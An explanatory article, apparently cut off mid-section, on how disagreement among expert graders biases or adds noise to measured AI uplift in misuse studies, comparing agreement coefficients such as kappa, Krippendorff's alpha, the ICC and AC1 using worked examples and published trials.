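# How grader disagreement affects measured uplift and statistical power in AI misuse studies

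## How uplift studies are graded and the ways graders disagree

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet, on a task relevant to misuse. AI developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, because a model's high exam scores do not show that it would help an untrained person do anything dangerous. Researchers also use the term for trials of AI's effect on programmers, lawyers or students. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials and discussed 16 studies with them. Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse, and the median sample was 110 people. The interviewers call the term a misnomer because some of these trials find no improvement.

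Researchers usually assign each participant at random to one of two groups, called arms. The control arm uses the internet, and the treatment arm uses the internet and the model. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average except for access to the model, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model once they have ruled out chance. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Other teams use more arms. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues used three in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise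 the plan.

### Why experts score written plans

The most important outcome in a misuse study is whether the participant could carry out the task, but researchers cannot responsibly let anyone try. Participants instead write a plan, and expert graders score it. Gupta and colleagues call this arrangement irreducibly artificial because a grader's estimate of whether a plan would succeed cannot be checked against an actual attempt.

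Researchers can avoid relying on graders in some settings, but the alternatives have drawbacks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a set of stand-in laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and used instruments to check the results against numerical criteria. Only 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the internet arm completed the main sequence of tasks, which left very few successes from which to estimate an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends taking several well-defined measurements at key points in the work, so that a trial yields more than a single yes or no. Questions with fixed answers cost less than laboratory trials. In five of the eight benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants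 select answers from a list, so scoring takes no expert judgement. But these questions give little evidence of whether someone can assemble a complete and workable plan. Hong and colleagues write that most earlier public human studies concentrated on text-based planning and on finding information.

Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses points. OpenAI's graders scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues' graders scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the likelihood of success as a percentage. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report that accompanies the model) describes a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure.

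A rubric reduces how much graders rely on their own judgement but does not eliminate it. Under OpenAI's accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step received no points for the more advanced steps in that category. Two graders who disagree about one early step can therefore give scores several points apart, even if they agree about every later step.

### Blinded grading

Grading is blinded when the graders do not know which arm produced the work. Without blinding, a grader who expects AI to help may score the AI-assisted plans generously, and this bias then appears in the data as an effect of the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, recommends that researchers strip identifying metadata from the work, shuffle its order and choose graders who have no other role in the study. Gupta and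 colleagues also had staff remove phrases that revealed the arm, such as a participant's remark that the model had told them something.

Participants nearly always know whether they have an AI model, and knowing may make them work harder or more confidently. Any such effect is already in the plan when graders see it. For this reason, the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described blinding graders as a partial remedy.

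Writing style can also undermine blinding. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more task-relevant detail. A grader who notices this can guess which study arm the answer came from, and even one who doesn't guess may let the length affect the score. Even when blinding works, two graders can still give the same plan a 4 and a 7.

### The statistical terms

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it is useful because the variances of independent sources of variation add up. The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if researchers repeated the trial many times with new participants. For the mean of *n* independent scores, the standard error is the standard deviation divided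 by the square root of *n*, so quadrupling the number of participants halves the standard error.

The raw difference is the treatment mean minus the control mean, in points on the scoring scale. In OpenAI's study, the raw difference in accuracy for expert participants was 0.88 points on a 10-point scale. The standardized effect, written *d*, is the raw difference divided by the within-arm standard deviation. It lets readers compare trials that used different scales. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report both.

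A difference between groups is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely arise by chance when the model has no effect, usually less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a trial finds a significant difference when an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the main tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

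The true score of a plan is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of qualified graders. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance in scores within one arm of the trial that comes from differences in true scores. At a reliability of 0.5, half the variance comes from differences between plans and half comes from the graders.

A plan's true score is only the consensus of a hypothetical pool of experts, so a plan can have a high true score and still fail in practice. If every expert overrates fluent prose, the overrating becomes part of the true score, and comparing graders won't reveal it because comparison only detects errors that graders don't all share. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this as a separate threat to a trial, since AI may raise scores through fluency or length without improving the underlying capability.

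### A model of one score

A simple equation describes how a single score comes about:

score = condition mean + participant's true deviation + grader severity + grader error

The condition mean is the average true score in the participant's arm. The true deviation is how far the true score of this participant's plan is above or below that average. Severity is the grader's constant tendency to score all work lower or higher than other graders do; it is negative for a harsh grader and positive for a lenient one. Grader error is the difference between the grader's score and the true score that remains after subtracting severity.

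Suppose the control mean is 4.0 and one control participant writes a plan with a true score of 5.5, which is 1.5 points above the mean. A grader who scores every plan one point too low but favors this one by half a point gives it 4.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 5.0.

This model assumes that grader errors average zero over many plans, are independent of one another and have the same typical size in both arms. The error term includes both random variation and consistent differences in judgment. For example, a tired grader might score the same plan differently on another day, while a grader who knows one technique unusually well might consistently mark down every plan that handles it loosely. When each grader reads each plan only once, the distinction makes little difference because both appear as unexplained gaps between one grader and the rest.

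When all graders share the same severity, or when each of them scores every plan, reliability follows directly from the model:

ρ = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of grader error)

If different graders score different plans, the variance of their severities joins the error variance in the denominator, and reliability falls.

### Random error and severity in six plans

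The table shows three control plans and three treatment plans, each scored by the same two graders. Grader A is lenient (severity +1) and Grader B is harsh (severity −1). Each score is the true score plus the grader's severity plus the error in the column beside it. The true raw difference is 2 points.

| Plan | Arm | True score | A's error | A's score | B's error | B's score | Average of A and B |
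|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | 2 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Control | 4 | +1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Control | 6 | 0 | 7 | −1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | Treatment | 4 | +2 | 7 | −1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Treatment | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | Treatment | 8 | +1 | 10 | +1 | 8 | 9.0 |
| Control mean | | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Treatment mean | | 6 | +1 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Raw difference | | 2 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

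Grader A finds a difference of 3 instead of the true 2 because A's random errors happened to favor the treatment plans by a point on average. With six other plans, they might have favored the control plans, and over many repetitions they would average out to zero. Random error therefore adds noise to the raw difference without biasing it. Averaging the two graders' scores cuts the error in the difference from 1 point to half a point in this case. More participants would also shrink it, because errors on more plans have more chance to offset one another.

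Severity accounts for the most visible disagreement in the table, but it does not change the raw difference between the treatment and control means. On plan 4, the graders are five points apart, and two of those points come from severity. Grader A scores one point high in both the control and treatment groups, so subtracting one mean from the other removes the extra point. The same subtraction removes the effect of B scoring one point low. This holds whenever every grader scores every plan, however harsh or lenient each grader is.

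This does not hold for the uplift ratio, which is the treatment mean divided by the control mean. With the errors set to zero, A's ratio would be 7/5, or 1.4, and B's would be 5/3, or about 1.67, while the true ratio is 1.5.

Having every grader score every plan is expensive, so larger studies divide the work. Gupta and colleagues had 11 or 12 technical graders in each of their four domains and had two of them score each plan, with additional graders for the operational side. When graders score different plans, the effect of their severity on the result depends on how the organizers assign the plans.

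If each grader scores three of the same six plans, there are 20 ways to divide them. Ignoring the errors, the raw difference is 2.67 in the nine divisions where the harsh grader gets two control plans and one treatment plan, and 1.33 in the nine where the harsh grader gets one control plan and two treatment plans. In the last two divisions, each grader scores a whole arm. The difference is 4 if the harsh grader scores the control arm and 0 if the harsh grader scores the treatment arm. If the organizers choose among the 20 at random, the average difference is exactly 2. Random assignment therefore turns the difference in severity into noise. A single trial may be well off, but the procedure favors neither arm, and the misses get smaller as the number of plans grows.

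Grading biases the measured uplift when the assignment procedure gives harsh graders more plans from one arm. If the harsh grader always receives two thirds of the treatment plans and one third of the control plans, the expected error is the gap in severity multiplied by the difference between those shares, or 2 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.67 points. The measured uplift then averages 1.33 points instead of 2, whether the trial has 60 plans or 6,000.

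This can happen by accident, for example when an organizer sends out the control plans in March and the treatment plans in May, to whichever graders are free. A single grader can also cause it by growing stricter over time, if one arm's plans are graded first. Shuffling the plans guards against that, and *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that researchers monitor graders for drift. Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution with laboratory samples, mixing the two arms together in batches before assessment.

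Differences in grader severity can distort comparisons between separate trials more than comparisons within one trial. Anthropic's system card compares 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview with 10 from an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. If different graders had scored the two trials, the full difference in their severity would be included in the measured difference between the models. The earlier trial had its own control arm of 11 people, and comparing each model with the controls from its own trial would remove that difference in severity, as long as the same graders scored both arms.

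### When graders see different gaps between the arms

A grader's severity is, by definition, the same for every plan they grade. Graders may also differ in how much better they find the AI-assisted plans, which is called the grader-by-condition difference. To include it, the model needs another term that applies only to AI-assisted plans and has a separate value for each grader.

The longer answers in OpenAI's study suggest one way grader disagreement could arise. The researchers could not tell whether higher completeness scores reflected more complete work or only more writing, since people who search the internet do not always record every detail they find. One grader may take the extra detail as a sign of competence, while another may see it as padding and look for the missing step. Gupta and colleagues instructed their technical graders not to penalize plans for using brief bullet points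 where the participant could evidently have supplied more detail. The instruction is sensible, but graders have to decide for themselves what is evident, and their decisions may differ between terse and fluent plans.

Suppose an unlimited pool of graders would find a gap of 2.0 points between the arms. A trial uses two of them, one who consistently sees a gap of 3.0 and one who sees 1.6. Both score every plan, so any difference in their severity cancels, and with enough participants random error fades too. The raw difference then settles at 2.3, the average for these two graders. Recruiting more participants shrinks the standard error around 2.3 but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 2.0. Only more graders can do that, so the number of graders limits what a trial can establish, however many participants it has.

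A small trial can hardly detect a grader-by-condition difference. In the six-plan table, Grader A sees a gap of 3 and Grader B a gap of 2, which looks like such a difference but is entirely random error. To tell the two apart, researchers need the same graders to score many plans from both arms. A single agreement coefficient, the usual summary of how closely graders' scores match, does not isolate the grader-by-condition difference.

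### The example trial

We illustrate the size of these effects with an invented trial, called the example trial. It has 20 participants in each arm, and graders score each plan from 0 to 10. The true mean is 4.0 in the control arm and 5.6 in the treatment arm. Within each arm, the true scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, and a single grader's error also has a standard deviation of 2.0. Graders have the same severity and show no grader-by-condition differences unless a calculation adds them.

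The true raw difference is 1.6 points, so the true *d* is 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8. At that size, a randomly chosen treatment plan is better than a randomly chosen control plan about 71% of the time. If researchers could observe true scores, the standard error of the raw difference would be 2.0 × √(2/20), or 0.63 points.

With one grader, the plans and the grader each contribute 4 to the variance of scores within an arm, so reliability is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Two graders reading the same plan would differ by about 2.3 points on average, and by 3 points or more on roughly 29% of plans. Gupta and colleagues called in an additional grader when the gap reached 3 points.

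The example's sample size is within the range of published studies. Anthropic's arms had 6 to 12 people, OpenAI's had 25 in each of its two cohorts, and Gupta and colleagues' had 35 to 49 in each domain. The example's effect size is somewhat optimistic. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers who lack benchmarks from their own field to plan for a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4, at most half the example's value, so a real trial of this size may well have a smaller effect to detect.

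For convenience, the calculations assume that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), although a scale from 0 to 10 can only approximate one. With a single grader, the bell curve would put about 8% of control scores below 0 and about 6% of treatment scores above 10. Real graders would record most of these at or near the ends of the scale. The approximation is good enough to show how large the effects of grader error are, but researchers planning a trial would do better to simulate the scale they intend to use.

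## Statistics that measure agreement between graders

Studies usually report how well their graders agree as one number, an agreement coefficient. Researchers can choose from many coefficients, which give values from 0.12 to 0.87 for the two graders in the six-plan table above. The formulas differ in how they treat near misses and severity, in their baseline for agreement by chance, and in whether they describe one grader or the average of several.

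### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of plans on which two graders give the same result, divided by the number they both graded. It is easy to understand and works reasonably well for pass or fail verdicts. On a scale with many points, it depends heavily on what counts as the same result. Two graders in the example trial would give identical whole-number scores to about 14% of the plans and come within one point of each other on about 40%.

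Graders would also agree some of the time without reading anything. If each of them passed half the plans at random, they would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For pass or fail verdicts, chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes Scott's pi, which has the same form but uses the average of the two pass rates for both graders. Kappa and pi are equal when both graders pass the same share of plans.

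Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so scores of 4 and 5 lower it as much as scores of 4 and 10. This makes it a poor fit for long scales. In the six-plan table, the graders give the same score to one plan, so agreement is 17% and kappa is 0.12, although both give the best plan their highest score.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

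weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights, the most common choice for scores, measure a disagreement as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a 4 against a 7 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5. With linear weights, the 4 against a 7 counts only three times as much. The chance term is the average disagreement when every score from one grader is paired with every score from the other. In the six-plan table, the observed mean squared gap is 8.5 and the chance value is 16.2, so the quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 8.5/16.2, or 0.47.

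Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure, but its chance term pools all the scores, regardless of who gave them, and averages the disagreement over every pair. For the six plans, the chance value is 14.2 and alpha is 0.40. Researchers can calculate alpha with any number of graders and with missing scores, which suits a study that sends each plan to two graders out of a dozen. Nominal alpha treats every mismatch alike, ordinal alpha uses ranks, and interval alpha uses the squared difference between scores, as in this calculation. Readers can't be sure what a reported alpha means unless the study names the version.

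Differences in severity between graders lower both coefficients. Grader A's six scores average 6.5 and Grader B's average 4.0, and the square of this 2.5-point gap makes up 6.25 of the observed disagreement of 8.5. When every grader scores every plan, differences in severity cancel out of the raw difference between the trial's arms, so a low alpha can come mostly from disagreement that doesn't affect the trial's result.

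### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the plans. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) defines the ICC for one grader by the formula already given for reliability, so an ICC calculated within one arm estimates ρ.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a family of formulas. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out six of them in 1979, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong added more in 1996. Two choices matter most for uplift studies. The first is whether differences in graders' severity count as error, as they do in an absolute-agreement ICC but not in a consistency ICC. The second, which applies to both kinds, is whether the ICC describes the scores of one grader or the average scores of *k* graders. In the table, *T* is the variance of true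 scores, *S* the variance of the graders' severities and *E* the variance of grader error.

| Form | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Formula | Value for the six plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, one grader | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | T ÷ (T + E) | 0.77 |
| Absolute agreement, one grader | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | T ÷ (T + S + E) | 0.52 |
| Consistency, average of *k* | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | T ÷ (T + E/k) | 0.87 |
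| Absolute agreement, average of *k* | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | T ÷ (T + (S + E)/k) | 0.68 |

The last column uses *k* = 2 and the standard estimates from an analysis of variance, which are 4.6 for *T*, 2.9 for *S* and 1.35 for *E*. Six plans are far too few for dependable estimates, but they show how much the ICC can vary with the form used. A paper could correctly report an ICC of either 0.52 or 0.87 for these two graders.

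The consistency form of the ICC applies if every grader scores every plan, and the absolute-agreement form is better if different graders score different plans. Shrout and Fleiss also give a one-way form, ICC(1,1), for studies in which each plan has its own set of graders, so graders' severity cannot be separated from error.

*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) illustrates the distinction with people's ratings of how ready drivers of automated cars were to take back control. Normalizing each rater's scores to remove differences in how they used the scale raised the absolute-agreement ICC considerably but did not change the consistency ICC.

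The step from one grader to several follows the Spearman-Brown formula, in which ρ is the one-grader value:

reliability of the average of *k* graders = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. For accuracy, one of those qualities, a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.30, and the average of about five people's ratings had a reliability of 0.69. Ordinal alpha was 0.28, close to the reliability of a single rating, because alpha measures the reliability of individual ratings regardless of how many graders take part.

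The same study shows why it helps to compare several coefficients. Müller and colleagues report a one-way ICC of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities, which looks more like a problem in fitting the model than a finding about the raters. Differences in severity, which they give as the reason, can't explain the zeros. Both the one-way ICC and their formula for one person's reliability count severity as error, so with conversations spread across many raters the two should nearly match.

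### When few plans succeed

Agreement on pass or fail verdicts is hardest to interpret when almost every plan fails. Suppose two graders each judge 50 plans:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Grader A fails** | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| **Total** | 4 | 46 | 50 |

The graders agree on 46 of the 50 plans, or 92%. Each grader passes 8% of the plans, so chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. If each grader passed half the plans and they still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

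Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of how consistently clinicians read spinal scans, describes two versions. In the first, kappa is low despite high observed agreement because chance agreement is also high, as happens here. In the second, kappa is higher when the graders' totals differ than when they match. If Grader A had passed all four disputed plans and Grader B none, A would have passed three times as many plans as B, but kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.47.

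Kilem Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, in 2008. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* he presents it as a paradox-resistant alternative to an unstable kappa. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × average pass rate × (1 − average pass rate)

In the example, the chance term is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.147) ÷ (1 − 0.147), or about 0.91. Gwet reasons that graders agree by chance only when they guess, and that two people guessing between two options agree half the time. He estimates how often graders guess from how evenly the verdicts divide, so the estimate is low when nearly all plans fail. The chance term can never exceed 0.5.

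Kappa and AC1 differ here only because they use different baselines for disagreement. Two graders who each passed 8% of the 50 plans at random would disagree on 7.4 of them on average, and kappa uses this figure as its baseline. The real graders disagreed on 4 plans, so kappa is 1 − 4/7.4, or 0.46. AC1 uses a baseline of 42.6, so it is 1 − 4/42.6, or 0.91.

Gwet's supporters think kappa's baseline is wrong. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders, reports that four pairs of clinicians agreed 88% to 100% of the time on one disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757. The study argues that the coefficient should reflect such high agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), in which three evaluators judged the quality of 57 medical trials, also favors AC1. Klein (2018),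 in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that kappa stays popular despite its known weaknesses partly because statistical packages have offered few alternatives.

The argument against AC1 is that it can be high even when graders can't tell good plans from bad. If each grader in the example passed four plans at random, they would agree on about 85% of the plans. Kappa would average about 0, but AC1 would be about 0.83. Graders who shared only the knowledge that successes are rare could therefore get an AC1 almost as high as the 0.91 in the example.

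This objection is decisive for an uplift study because the trial depends on identifying the few plans that would succeed, and the graders in the example did that poorly. When one grader passed a plan, the other agreed only half the time, compared with 96% of the time when one failed a plan. Kappa reflects the weak agreement on successes, while AC1 mostly reflects the strong agreement on failures.

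But kappa is very imprecise when there are so few successes. If Grader B had passed one more of the plans that A passed, kappa would have risen from 0.46 to 0.63. If B had instead failed one of the two plans that both passed, it would have fallen to 0.23. Successes were this rare in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In such a study, the four counts in the table are more informative than any coefficient, and readers can use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

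### How the ICC depends on the plans

The ICC also depends on the material being graded. It compares grader error with the spread of true scores, so it can be low because the graders make large errors or because the plans have similar true scores.

In the example trial, where true scores and grader error both have a variance of 4, the ICC for one grader is 0.50. If the same graders, with the same accuracy, scored plans whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, the ICC would be 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.20. With a standard deviation of 3.0, it would be 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69.

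The ICC can be low even when graders hardly differ, if the plans are all similarly weak. Suppose novices write plans that are nearly all bad, with true scores averaging about 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the graders' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two graders are within a point of each other on about 84% of the plans, but the ICC is only 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26. A reader who saw only the ICC would conclude that these graders were much worse than those in the example trial, even though their errors are a quarter of the size.

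Peer review of grant proposals has the same problem. When analysts look only at proposals of similar quality, the estimated reliability is likely to be zero under many scenarios, even if the reviewers are reliable enough across the full range of proposals. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules* (Martinková, Netík and Hladká, 2024) describes software that demonstrates this, drawing on work by Elena Erosheva and colleagues.

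A study can guard against this misreading by reporting both the ICC and the typical size of grader error in points. When each score comes from one grader, the typical error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − ICC). In the example trial, this is 2.83 × √0.5, or 2.0 points.

Pooling the two arms, by contrast, raises the ICC. If AI-assisted plans are better on average, combining them with the control plans increases the variation between plans, and the ICC formula includes this treatment effect in the true variance. With arms of equal size, this adds the square of half the raw difference between their means. In the example trial that is 0.8², or 0.64, so the true variance rises from 4 to 4.64 and the ICC from 0.50 to 4.64 ÷ 8.64 = 0.54.

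The increase is small here because the effect is small compared with the spread of scores. If the model raised scores by 4 points, the pooled ICC would be 0.67 with the same graders. A trial that found a large uplift would therefore appear to have better graders than one that found none. Pooling participants of different skill, such as OpenAI's biology experts and students, can inflate the ICC in the same way.

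To avoid this, researchers can calculate the ICC separately in each arm or subtract each arm's mean first. In the six-plan table, giving each grader a separate mean for each arm reduces the one-grader consistency ICC from 0.77 to 0.70. Separate ICCs are also useful because plans may vary more in one arm than in the other. If everyone in the treatment arm follows the same model's advice and writes a similar plan, that arm's ICC will fall even if the graders are just as accurate.

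### Alpha and ICC in the biomarker study

The choice of coefficient can strongly affect how much graders appear to agree. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that searches data from wearable devices for possible signs of disease. Experts scored research reports written by this system and by others on seven qualities. Ordinal alpha ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 across the qualities and was 0.44 overall. The ICCs for the same qualities ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and the overall ICC was 0.89.

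Kim and colleagues used ICC(3,k), the consistency form for the average of all the graders, which is the most favorable of the four forms in the table above. They attribute the gap to severity, saying that the experts differed in how strictly they scored but agreed strongly on which systems were better. The reports also varied widely in quality, with the systems averaging 3.74, 2.12 and 1.63 on a 5-point scale, and a spread that large raises any ICC.

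We can check this explanation against a second panel in the same study. Twelve clinicians each rated 17 candidate biomarkers, again on seven qualities, and this time Kim and colleagues also published the ICC for a single clinician. The table shows the qualities with the highest and lowest agreement and one in between.

| Quality rated | Ordinal alpha | ICC(3,1), one clinician | ICC(3,k), average of twelve |
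|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Most of the gap between the low figures and the high ones comes from averaging. Going from ICC(3,1), which measures the reliability of a single clinician's scores, to the reliability of the average of twelve clinicians adds 0.32 to 0.51, and the Spearman-Brown formula reproduces this increase almost exactly. Differences in clinicians' severity explain little of the gap, because ICC(3,1) excludes them and is only 0.02 to 0.10 higher than alpha across the seven qualities.

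The high figures are right for Kim and colleagues' study, because their analysis used the average of the twelve clinicians, but they don't apply to a study with fewer graders. If two graders of the same quality scored each plan in an uplift study, the reliability of their average would be between 0.53 and 0.77, and a single grader's would be between 0.36 and 0.63.

### Verbal labels and cutoffs

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word such as "moderate" or "excellent." The best-known scale, which J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published for kappa in 1977, labels values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

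Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. For the ICC, authors often cite Terry Koo and Mae Li, who call values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent. Other authors, such as Kim and colleagues, use different cutoffs. They set the threshold for excellent at 0.75 and so called their overall ICC of 0.89 excellent, though it would be good on Koo and Li's scale.

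These scales ignore how rare successes are, how varied the plans are and how many graders contribute to an average, although all three can change a coefficient even when the graders stay the same. They also suggest too much precision in small samples. In the rare-success example, changing one verdict would move kappa from moderate to either fair or substantial. *Impact of Social Relationships on Peer Assessment in E-Learning* (2024) reports an average-score ICC of 0.588 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.486 to 0.675, which spans poor and moderate reliability on Koo and Li's scale.

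Authors also apply verbal labels to coefficients that the scales behind them were not designed for. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, had two people check an AI model's scores for 282 tutoring conversations and reported a "moderate" AC1 of 0.58. The two people accepted the model's scores 78.9% of the time on average. These figures imply that they agreed with each other on about 72% of the conversations and that Scott's pi was about 0.16, which Landis and Koch would call slight.

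The example trial's 0.50 is on the border of "poor," but it is slightly better than reviewers of scientific work usually achieve. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a review of 48 studies of journal peer review, in which the average ICC was 0.34 and the average kappa 0.17. Bartoš and Martinková chose one-grader reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.45 for their simulations because evaluations of grant review had found values in that range.

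How reliable graders need to be depends on how researchers use the scores, so no single cutoff suits every purpose. A reliability of 0.50 is a weak basis for deciding whether one particular plan would work, but it may be enough for comparing the averages of two large groups.

### Which coefficients can serve as reliability

Some calculations need a numerical value for ρ rather than a label. The main one is the attenuation formula, which estimates how much grader error shrinks the standardized effect. Only a few of the coefficients are suitable for this formula.

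An ICC is suitable if it is calculated within the arms and describes the same kind of score that the analysis uses. If the analysis averages two graders' scores, the ICC should be for that average. The choice between consistency and absolute agreement again depends on whether every grader scores every plan.

Quadratic-weighted kappa and interval alpha can approximate ρ. Both compare squared gaps between scores with the gaps expected by chance, so they equal the one-grader ICC in large samples with equally severe graders. If severities differ but all graders score every plan, both underestimate ρ. If researchers calculated them on both arms together, both statistics tend to overestimate it. Ordinal alpha and linear-weighted kappa are rougher approximations because they measure gaps differently.

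Percent agreement, AC1 and a pass/fail kappa cannot replace ρ for the underlying scores. Kappa, for example, changes with the passing cutoff even when the reliability of the scores stays the same. In the example trial's control arm, one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.50. If both graders passed the plans they scored above 4, the arm's average, the kappa for their verdicts would be about 0.33. If they passed only the plans they scored above 8, it would be about 0.23.

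Bartoš and Martinková show that if scores follow a bell curve, their reliability and the share of applicants selected together determine how often a selection procedure picks the wrong people. In principle, researchers can reverse this kind of calculation to estimate reliability from a kappa and a pass rate. For the rare-success example, this gives a reliability of about 0.76, between the kappa of 0.46 and the AC1 of 0.91. The estimate depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption and on the two plans that both graders passed, so it can't replace the original scores.

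## What uplift studies report about grader agreement

Even well-documented uplift studies give little information about how closely their graders agreed. Trials by RAND, OpenAI and Amazon had 672 participants in total and based their main results on expert scores, but none of the three accounts gives an agreement coefficient in its text. All three give the number of experts who scored each piece of work, and two describe what happened when those experts disagreed. Readers can use these details to work out limits on how reliable the scores could have been.

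### Discussion among RAND's graders

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial that the research organization RAND ran in 2023 with teams instead of individuals. Twelve main teams of three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Three extra teams, whose members had different kinds of experience, also had a model.

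Four biology experts scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts scored their operational feasibility, both on a 9-point scale. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two panels' averages and took the square root to get a viability score, so a plan that was weak in either respect scored low. Among the 12 main teams, viability averaged 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a model. If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time.

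The small overall difference combines two larger ones in opposite directions. Biological feasibility scores were 0.75 points lower with a model, and operational feasibility scores were 0.31 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each depends on only four people's judgment.

The graders followed a Delphi procedure, in which experts give an opinion, hear one another's reasons and then revise. They scored the plans separately before a two-day meeting. At the meeting, the expert who had given a plan the lowest score spoke first, then the one who had given the highest, then the others. Everyone then submitted a final score, and the analysis used only these.

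Mouton and colleagues write that the graders were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases" and that discussion changed their scores only modestly. They also report that an average fall of more than 0.50 points accompanied the formal discussion. These statements can both be true, since a panel's average falls by half a point if two of its four members each lower their score by one point. But a fall this large is more than twice the difference between the arms.

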